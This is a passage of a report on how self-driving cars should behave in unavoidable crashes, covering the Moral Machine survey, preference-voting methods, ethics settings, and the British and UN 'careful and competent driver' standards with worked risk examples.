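The largest survey on the subject is the Moral Machine, an online experiment run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) justify the survey by arguing that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave in a dilemma, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to buy the cars or share the road with them.

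Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add two moral reasons. The first is that, in a democracy, matching what the public wants counts to some extent in a policy's favour. The second is that moral theories rest partly on intuitions about particular cases, and these intuitions come from a small number of philosophers, whose lives and backgrounds may be unusual. A government that listened only to these philosophers would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

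### What the Moral Machine found

In each session, visitors to the Moral Machine website faced 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. They chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed between one and five characters. The characters came from a cast of 20, including a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

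The researchers varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. From June 2016 the site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene.

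The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. Respondents also preferred to spare people crossing legally and, less strongly, people of high status, fit people, women and pedestrians. They had only a slight preference for staying on course. Almost half a million respondents gave details about themselves, such as their age, income and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

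Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters.

| Cluster | Where | How its preferences differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for saving the larger number |
| Eastern | Many Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young, and a weaker one for people of high status |
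| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule | Stronger preferences for the young, women, fit people and those of high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

Respondents in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. A rule based on votes would therefore depend on whom the government included in the electorate. Savulescu and colleagues note that the preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians was stronger than the preference for sparing the young in the Eastern cluster, but weaker in the global ranking.

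Public preferences conflict when a child steps out from behind parked cars and the car could avoid the child by swerving into an adult on the pavement. Respondents spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult, which favours swerving. But the adult is where the law says pedestrians should be, and the car would have to leave its course to hit them, which are both reasons not to swerve. The separate preferences don't settle the case until someone decides how to combine them.

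### Turning answers into a rule

Some of the Moral Machine's creators worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University on a way to do this. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people. Its method has four steps.

They first collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes, and describe each outcome by features such as how many girls or elderly men die and whether they were crossing legally.

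Next, a program estimates how much weight each voter gives to each feature. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by the voter's weights. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is:

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

Here β is the voter's list of weights, β · x is the score of outcome x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the value-of-life model, the probability of choosing an outcome depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the voter chooses an outcome that scores 1 point higher with a probability of about 84 per cent. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

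The program then averages all the voters' weights, which it can do long before any car is in danger. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and selects the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this method only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law does not determine what the car should do.

An invented example with three voters shows how the averaging works. The car can either stay in its lane and kill a child, or swerve onto the pavement and kill an adult.

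| Voter | Child dies | Adult dies | Car mounts pavement | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −8 | −3 | 0 | −8 | −3 | Swerve |
| Ben | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Stay |
| Carla | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | Stay |
| Average | −4 | −2 | −1 | −4 | −3 | Swerve |

Two of the three voters want the car to stay in its lane, but the car swerves because Ana's weights are so large. The program only has data on which outcomes people choose, so a large weight means that a voter's choices follow a very regular pattern. Someone who spares the child every time gets a larger weight than someone who agonises and sometimes chooses differently. Averaging therefore gives more power to predictable voters, who may or may not have the strongest feelings.

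Such reversals seem to be rare in practice. In 3,000 test dilemmas based on the Moral Machine data, the average weights gave the same result as pooling the voters' individual models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models were accurate. Each voter had answered only about 14 questions, and in a simulation with invented voters, the method needed 30 answers from each to select the right outcome 84.3 per cent of the time and 100 to reach 92.4 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the error should cancel out over a million voters, and that later work improved the estimates by assuming that voters somewhat resemble one another.

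### Who answered

The Moral Machine's respondents were people who had internet access, had heard of the site and wanted to answer questions about who should die in a car crash. They were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

They can also reasonably reply that the answers vary between countries in ways that match known cultural differences, which would be surprising if the answers mainly reflected the tastes of people who like online games. Better evidence came from two critics, Bigman and Gray (2020), who in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* put simpler versions of the questions to samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain. When they forced people to choose between two groups, as the Moral Machine had,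 they got much the same results. Self-selection therefore does not seem to have distorted the main findings in those two countries, though this is weak evidence about countries where few people are online.

### What the ballot leaves out

Bigman and Gray objected to the forced choice. Respondents who think a person's sex should not affect a car's decision cannot say so when the only options are killing the man and killing the woman. Bigman and Gray therefore gave about half of their 2,352 participants the additional option of treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. In another of their studies, 89.9 per cent preferred to allow cars whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over cars whose decisions also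 depended on age, sex and status.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's main study, where two of the options mentioned killing but the equal option described only treating lives equally. They argue that it would be just as accurate to say the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a follow-up study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

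Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that users could open after finishing their dilemmas. It had a slider for each factor, and users could set it in the middle to show that the factor should not matter. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 users. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where users still wanted to save younger people. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating them, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question. The result for status is the most striking, because people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas and then rejected that preference when the slider showed it to them.

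A more recent experiment shows that "equal treatment" is itself unclear. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that ignores people's age or sex still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the groups from one crash to the next. All three rules are impartial, but they are not equal in every sense, since staying on course gives whoever is in front of the car no chance of being spared.

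Paulo and colleagues presented 102 people with three dilemmas in which they could either choose a victim by personal features or follow a rule that ignored those features. Participants chose the rule 76 per cent of the time when it was staying on course, 67 per cent when it was random choice and 61 per cent when it was alternation. Most were willing to ignore sex (90 per cent) and status (74 per cent), but when the dilemma was between a child and an elderly person, most wanted to save the child. Comparing the studies shows that answers about age depend heavily on the question asked.

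| Study | Alternative to choosing by age | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, main study | Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, follow-up | Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering age | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a government could probably get a majority for or against cars that ignore age by choosing how to phrase the ballot. Whoever writes the question would then have much of the power that a vote is supposed to give to the public. The danger is smaller for sex and social status, because large majorities wanted cars to ignore them under every wording that included that option.

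### Majorities that discriminate

The Moral Machine did not ask whether a car should spare people of one race or religion over another. Savulescu and colleagues think that many respondents would have favoured their own group, as people have in smaller studies, and that policymakers should ignore such a preference however strong it is. They quote the philosopher John Harris, who finds it outrageous that anyone would use a sample of preferences to decide who lives and who dies. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, similarly object that the Moral Machine reduces ethics to imitating the majority. Large majorities once believed that women should be subordinate to men, and people had to argue against that view to change it.

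Supporters of a vote can accept all this and restrict the ballot, just as democratic constitutions prevent majorities from taking away minorities' rights. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, engineers could delete the features for sex and profession before averaging the weights. German law already forbids such features. Most people also seem to want this restriction, according to Bigman and Gray's studies, so it would rarely go against the public's considered wishes. The ballot could still cover how many people are at risk, whether the car should leave its lane, and how to weigh passengers against pedestrians.

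Restricting the ballot doesn't fully protect minorities, because they can still lose on the remaining questions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study what happens when a system averages voters' weights. They imagine a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same views, and represent each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average arrow lies between them, but closer to the majority's than the groups' sizes would suggest.

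Their formula implies that a minority of 30 per cent gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputes if the arrows are at right angles. The figure falls as the minority and majority disagree more, to about 13 per cent if the arrows are 150 degrees apart.

The outcome is worse if people answer strategically. The majority has more than half the votes, so it can always exaggerate its answers just enough to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because no car would act on their answers. But in a binding vote, a motorists' club or a cycling campaign could advise its members how to answer.

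One alternative is to draw a single voter at random and adopt that person's preferences. Nobody would gain by lying about their preferences, and a 30 per cent minority would have a 30 per cent chance of getting its way. But few people would accept a lottery that lets one stranger decide how every car behaves. Using the median weight for each feature is harder to manipulate than using the average, but in Feffer and colleagues' example the median lets the majority win every dispute, even if everyone is honest.

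Losing a public vote is harder for a minority to accept when the result puts them in danger, although losing is not unjust in itself. If most voters drive and a few cycle, the drivers can vote to shift risk onto the cyclists without bearing it themselves. A fair vote would therefore need a limit on the danger it can impose on any group, and the voters cannot be the only ones to set that limit.

### Asking language models

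Researchers have also given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of these models on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He measured how much the same nine factors affected each model's choices, then calculated how far those nine numbers were from the human respondents' numbers.

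Larger models made choices closer to people's. The distance D shrank with the number of parameters S, roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10, so it was about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among small models.

Takemoto describes this as an improvement in moral judgement, but the human responses include the preferences for sparing fit and high-status people. A model that matched them perfectly would reproduce a bias that the respondents rejected when they used the sliders. A company might still use such a model as a cheap way to predict public reactions. It would be a poor substitute for a vote, because votes are held partly to give the people who live with the result a say in it.

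### The ethical knob

The other way to respect people's wishes is to let each owner decide. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose a control that sets how much weight a car gives to its passengers' lives compared with other people's. The control runs from an altruistic mode, which puts others first, to an egoistic mode, which puts the passengers first. An impartial mode in the middle gives everyone the same weight.

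Suppose a car can either hit a wall, with a 40 per cent chance of killing its only passenger, or carry on, with a 60 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. In impartial mode it hits the wall, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. If the owner has turned the knob so that the passenger counts double, the car compares 0.8 with 0.6 and carries on. The decision changes once the passenger counts for more than one and a half times as much as the pedestrian.

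The first argument for the knob is personal autonomy. The German commission worried about programmers deciding for passengers how to die, but an owner who has chosen the altruistic mode has made that decision personally. Contissa and colleagues add that a manufacturer may lack the legal excuse available to a driver in an emergency, whereas with the knob, the decision returns to someone whose life is at stake.

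Autonomy is a strong reason to let people risk their own lives for others, but a much weaker reason to let them endanger pedestrians, who have not chosen the car's ethics setting. Owners also travel with children and friends who may not share their values, and robotaxi passengers do not own the car. A company could let passengers choose the setting at the start of every ride, but many would probably keep the company's default.

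The knob also can't settle whether the car should hit the child or the adult, because the passenger is safe either way. More elaborate controls could let owners choose whom to save by age or other features, but Savulescu and colleagues expect that people would then program their cars to save people like themselves, or their own families.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who later helped to create the Moral Machine, asked Americans what cars should do and which cars they would buy. As Savulescu and colleagues recount, 76 per cent preferred cars that would save the most lives in an unavoidable crash. But when respondents rated how willing they would be to buy a car for themselves and their families, a car that protected its passengers scored 50 out of 100 and one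 that would sacrifice them scored 19. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives.

A person can give these answers without hypocrisy, believing that everyone would be safer if all cars minimised harm but seeing no reason to be the only one who buys such a car. Still, the survey suggests that many owners would set an ethical knob to favour themselves.

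### The argument for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that this would leave everyone worse off, including the owners who chose to protect themselves. They compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is.

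A table with invented numbers shows how this works. Dev and Ella each own a self-driving car. If both cars minimise total harm, each owner's yearly risk of death is 3 in a million. An owner who switches to a setting that protects their own passengers lowers their own risk by 1 in a million and raises the other's by 2 in a million.

| | Ella's car minimises harm | Ella's car protects Ella |
|---|---|---|
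| Dev's car minimises harm | Dev 3, Ella 3 | Dev 5, Ella 2 |
| Dev's car protects Dev | Dev 2, Ella 5 | Dev 4, Ella 4 |

If Ella's car minimises harm, Dev can cut his risk from 3 to 2 by setting his own car to protect him. If her car protects her, he can cut it from 5 to 4 the same way. The selfish setting is safer for him in both cases, and the same is true for Ella, so they both choose it and each end up with a risk of 4 instead of 3. Cooperation is difficult because strangers on the road don't know each other's settings and rarely meet twice. A law that requires every car to minimise harm gives each of them a risk of 3, so both have a selfish reason to support it.

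The conclusion assumes, among other things, that a selfish setting harms other people more than it benefits its owner. This is plausible, because a car that minimises total harm would protect its passengers anyway whenever that saved more lives. The assumption could be wrong if the car estimated harm poorly.

The table also treats Dev and Ella as equally vulnerable. Suppose Ella buys a very heavy car, so that Dev's selfish setting raises her risk by only 0.5. If both protect themselves, her risk is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, lower than the 3 she would have under the law, so she has a selfish reason to oppose it. Pedestrians who own no car have the opposite interest, since other people's selfish settings endanger them and they have no setting of their own. The law may still be fairer to them, but it would then be justified by fairness rather than by everyone's self-interest. The German commission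 made an assumption similar to the table's when it approved of programs that lower the risk to all road users equally.

The argument also assumes that owners care only about their own safety. If Dev gave Ella's risk more than half the weight of his own, he would not switch, because lowering his risk by 1 would not be worth raising hers by 2. Some people probably are that considerate, but the answers about buying cars suggest that many are not, at least when their families are in the car.

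Finally, the table leaves out the option of not buying a self-driving car. Suppose that driving oneself carries a risk of 10 in a million. Even a selfish buyer should prefer a car with the mandatory setting, which carries a risk of 3 in a million. But people do not always choose the safer option, and the 2016 respondents said that a mandate would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car. If more than one in seven would-be buyers kept driving themselves because of the mandate, the average risk would be higher than the 4 in a million that everyone would face with free settings. This calculation excludes the danger these drivers pose to other people.

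Savulescu and colleagues reply that a government can use incentives, or even compulsion, to get people to use the more ethical cars. There is also some reason to doubt that many people would refuse, since Waymo's passengers already travel without choosing an ethical setting. However, few of them may have thought about what the car would do in a dilemma.

If these assumptions roughly hold, Gogoll and Müller have a good argument against the knob's egoistic settings, but it does not apply to the altruistic ones. An owner who lowers the priority of their own life makes everyone else safer, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. A law could require at least the impartial setting and allow owners to choose more altruistic ones, perhaps only when they are travelling alone.

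## The careful and competent human driver as a legal standard

Britain requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and a UN forum adopted rules in June 2026 that use almost the same words. The British standard combines several of the proposals in this report. The government sets it, much as it might adopt an ethics committee's rules. It is based on human driving, as in the imitation position, but its model is an idealised good driver, closer to Gibea and Uszkai's driver with phronesis than to the average motorist.

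The phrase comes from the law on human motorists. In Britain, someone who drives below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver commits careless driving, and someone who falls far below it commits dangerous driving. Courts apply this standard to driving that has already happened, but a regulator has to apply it to a self-driving car before the car has carried a passenger.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

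The Automated Vehicles Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the commissions asked the public about three possible standards for a self-driving car: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions therefore recommended that a minister publish the standard.

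Under the Act, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether it passes, guided by a statement of safety principles that Parliament must approve. The statement aims to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the cars than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second, for example if cheap robotaxis drew passengers off buses and put many more vehicles on the road.

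### The ten draft principles

The department published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. The draft set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows, and listed ten principles.

| Principle | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Smooth and stable driving, even during unexpected events |
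| 3. Respond to hazards proactively | Predicting hazards and acting in time to avoid or minimise harm |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Keeping safe margins |
| 5. Behave predictably | Driving in a way others understand, and signalling clearly |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Minimising risk to occupants and others, with no disproportionate increase for any group |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Consideration for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people |
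| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Detecting and following their instructions |
| 9. Stay within design limits | Recognising those limits and having a plan for when the car may exceed them |
| 10. Suit the territory | Using data on human drivers that represents local conditions and good British drivers |

Officials derived most of the list from descriptions of good driving in the 80 responses to their 2025 request for evidence. Of these responses, 65 came from organisations, including eleven safety and road-user groups and seven developers or manufacturers but no disability group, according to the summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026). Officials sorted the behaviours described into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. They then added principles for machines, such as staying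 within design limits.

To test these behaviours, two government agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition, in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Some respondents wanted a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that trials in Britain would be too small to show whether a car had met such a target. A rough calculation supports this for deaths. Britain has about one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars had a lower rate, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year, would take 20 years. Injuries and minor collisions are much more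 common, so a company could compare those rates sooner, but still not before the cars were on the road.

Principle 10 partly settles whom the cars should copy. Developers who use data from human drivers should take it from drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This would exclude the speeding that behavioural cloning can pick up from ordinary motorists. It would also exclude the Bucharest drivers who cross a painted traffic island to free space for others, even if they are wise, so the government's good driver is more law-abiding than Gibea and Uszkai's.

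The department left out cyber security and explainability (the ability to account for what a car did) because it thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with them better. It also left out seatbelt checks, software updates, cooperation with investigators and the sharing of lessons from incidents. Some respondents objected that omitting explainability could weaken ethical oversight. Their objection is strongest for crashes in which the car could have hit someone else, since investigators would need to know whether and how the software had compared the two people.

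### Nothing on choosing between victims

The draft contains no rule for a crash in which the car must endanger one person or another. Principles 3 and 6 come closest, requiring the car to minimise harm. Taken literally, this favours hitting one adult on the pavement over five children in the road. The draft has no equivalent of the German commission's ban on offsetting victims, or of its protection for people not involved in creating the risk. A manufacturer could also take "minimise harm" to mean only that the car should brake as hard as it can.

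With one child in the road and one adult on the pavement, minimising harm does not clearly favour either. Principle 7 calls for consideration towards both children and pedestrians, and the adult is a pedestrian. Principle 1 favours staying in lane and states no exception for emergencies, so it is unclear whether the car may swerve even onto an empty pavement to save the child.

The German law of 2021 forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. The British draft has no such ban, and it names children and older adults as people who may need extra consideration. This is sensible advice about how fast to pass a school or a care home, but a manufacturer might also see it as a reason to spare a child over someone else in a crash, which the German law would prohibit.

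### What people made of the phrase

The department also commissioned *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (Department for Transport, 2026), for which researchers held six workshops on the standard with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle and its surroundings. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each area. Participants questioned an expert, discussed traffic scenarios and sorted kinds of evidence by how much they trusted each. They also completed surveys before and after the workshops.

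| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Careful and competent" is a reasonable benchmark | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 17.2% said no, 44.8% were unsure | 10.7% said no, 16.7% were unsure |
| The standard can apply to both humans and self-driving cars | 54.6% | 89.3% |

The participants were not a representative sample. Many first took "careful and competent" to mean roughly average, and support grew when the researchers showed them a chart that placed such a driver well above average. This is good evidence that people will accept a high standard once someone explains it, but weaker evidence that they support whatever level a regulator eventually applies.

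Participants disagreed widely about that level. One thought half of drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the best 5 per cent. Most drivers thought the majority of British motorists already met the standard. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and they described feeling unsafe near their homes.

Workshop participants also raised matters that the draft omits. Drivers in Leicester wanted cars to be able to "manage moral decisions", and non-drivers in the Norfolk group wanted them to obey the law "unless avoiding an accident". Participants generally thought that the government should set the standard and rejected the idea of manufacturers assessing their own cars. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 participants chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose records of collisions and injuries.

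### Since the consultation closed

The public consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a response yet. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on 10 September, the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft as a foundation but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Ministers still have to put a version before Parliament. They expect the wider regulations to be in place in the second half of 2027.

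People also disagree about how much say cities should have. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) set out criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Wolmar (2026) welcomes the report's call for more local accountability, but objects that central government is setting the timetable rather than London's own transport authority. About two dozen cars were then being tested in London, all with safety drivers.

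### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

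The first is a UN Regulation, and countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. This could remove much of what has kept German firms from selling the same car profitably abroad. The Regulation is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

The second text is a Global Technical Regulation, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, for members of another treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, says in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law, and to explain in writing if it decides that it cannot.

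Manufacturers must show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. They do this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. They also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the car's life, and they must monitor and report on its performance after sale, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains. The car must carry a safety data recorder.

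The UN Regulation also requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance in May 2026 asking manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this concept. A manufacturer might compare its car with a model of a driver, or show that the car behaves as a good driver would. A revised version of the UNECE guidance adds that no single approach is presumed better, so two companies could meet the same standard using different ideas of a good driver.

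China's national safety rules, which followed in August 2026, are more detailed. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the Chinese representative had told a UN working party in January that the country's regulation was based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with provisions added to suit its own system. More detailed rules leave a manufacturer less freedom to choose its own test. They can also become outdated sooner, and a company that meets the UN's general requirements may have to do more work to sell its cars in China.

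### How a careful driver becomes a number

A reference driver is a mathematical model of a human driver who responds to danger in a fixed way. A well-known example appears in an older UN rule, Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The regulation's guidance uses the model to work out which collisions such a system should avoid when another vehicle cuts in.

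The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger once the other vehicle has moved noticeably out of its lane. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when a vehicle doing 40 cuts in. The gap closes at about 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes, by another 2.9 metres while the brakes build up to full force, and by 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 12 metres, the driver would avoid one, so the automated system should too. With a gap of 8 metres, the guidance treats a collision as one that a careful driver could not have prevented.

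The result depends heavily on the reaction time. Some respondents to the British call for evidence wanted self-driving cars to react in less than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider a reasonable response time for human drivers. The next table shows the results for three reaction times in the earlier example of a child who steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 30 kilometres per hour.

| Driver | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Result |
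|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car in the earlier example | 0.5 s | 4.2 m | Stops 3.5 m short of the child |
| Regulation 157's model | 1.15 s | 9.6 m | Hits the child at about 28 km/h |
| Response time attributed to courts | 1.6 s | 13.3 m | Hits the child at 30 km/h |

Regulation 157's model was not designed for pedestrians, so the second row is only an illustration. But it shows that a car could hit a child it was able to avoid and still perform as well as a reference driver.

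Waymo has its own model of a human driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This imaginary driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and responds as quickly as attentive people do in recordings of real traffic conflicts. In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested the model in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, in place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes, while Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The British consultation paper says that such an "ideal human driver", as defined by an operator, may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

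### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The crash closely resembles the example of the child and the parked cars, except that nobody has suggested the car had to choose between two people.

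Waymo stated that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) to under 6 (10 km/h) before it hit the child. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour (23 km/h). By this comparison, the car did considerably better than a careful and competent driver.

In a simple reconstruction, the difference comes from when braking starts. If both the car and the model driver brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2 metres. The model driver therefore starts braking about 2 metres later. A car travelling at 17 miles per hour covers 2 metres in about a quarter of a second, so a small change in the model's reaction time would noticeably change the comparison.

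The comparison also starts with both drivers at 17 miles per hour. A careful driver who saw a school, children and double-parked cars might have been going more slowly. Suppose the car began braking half a second after the child appeared, which means the child was about 7 metres away when first visible. A human who reacted a quarter of a second later than the car, but was driving at 12 miles per hour (20 kilometres per hour), would have stopped about 80 centimetres short of the child. Waymo's comparison shows that its car reacted well once the child appeared, but not that it approached the school as a careful driver would.

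NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. This is the more demanding test, and it is closer to principle 3 of the British draft, under which cars should predict hazards as well as respond to them. It is also harder to quantify, because drivers disagree about how slowly to pass a school, whereas reaction times can be measured in a laboratory.

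### Is the standard too low for a machine?

Several respondents to the British call for evidence argued that accepting the standard of a good human driver means accepting too many of today's deaths and injuries, even though self-driving cars can watch in every direction and never get tired. A non-driver in the Norfolk workshop compared the cars to surgeons and thought they should exceed human standards.

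The department replies that the standard is well above the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure, and that stricter British rules would differ from the UN's and delay the cars' introduction. It also cites evidence that self-driving cars already surpass the average driver. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

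Waiting for a stricter standard could lead to many avoidable casualties. Suppose one standard would cut casualties by 70 per cent starting today, and a stricter one would cut them by 90 per cent but take two more years to meet. If the same number of cars were on the road either way, it would take nine years from today for the stricter standard to prevent as many casualties in total. But the government does not have to choose one standard permanently. Some respondents suggested reviewing it regularly, so that cars could start at the human level and have to improve as the technology does.

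The Waymo figures support the objection as well as the reply. If cars can already do much better than people, a company can meet a human standard without using its cars' full abilities. A regulator could keep the careful driver as a minimum and also require each car to avoid any collision it reasonably could with its own sensors and brakes. The car in the table that could stop for the child would then violate that requirement if it hit the child.

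### Is it too vague to test?

Participants in Stirling called the phrase "woolly" and complained that there were 15 different opinions about what it meant. Some respondents to the call for evidence said that British case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and therefore none for careful and competent driving.

Lawyers can reply that courts have applied the phrase to human drivers for decades without a complete definition. A general standard can also cover situations that nobody thought to list. But a court hears both sides and examines one incident in detail, whereas a regulator must approve software that will encounter millions of situations. ITS UK's request for metrics is therefore reasonable, even though the association represents an industry that would benefit from knowing exactly what it must do.

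Reference drivers make the standard more precise, but someone has to choose their reaction time, braking and speed. Under the UN guidance, this may well be the manufacturer, which could choose a slow-reacting model that its cars would easily beat. The approval authority can question the choice, and independent researchers could too if companies had to publish their models. Regulators could also agree on a few reference drivers and apply them to every company's cars, as Regulation 157 does for vehicles cutting in. The workshop participants who did not want manufacturers to assess themselves would probably prefer this approach.

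### Whom would a careful driver endanger?

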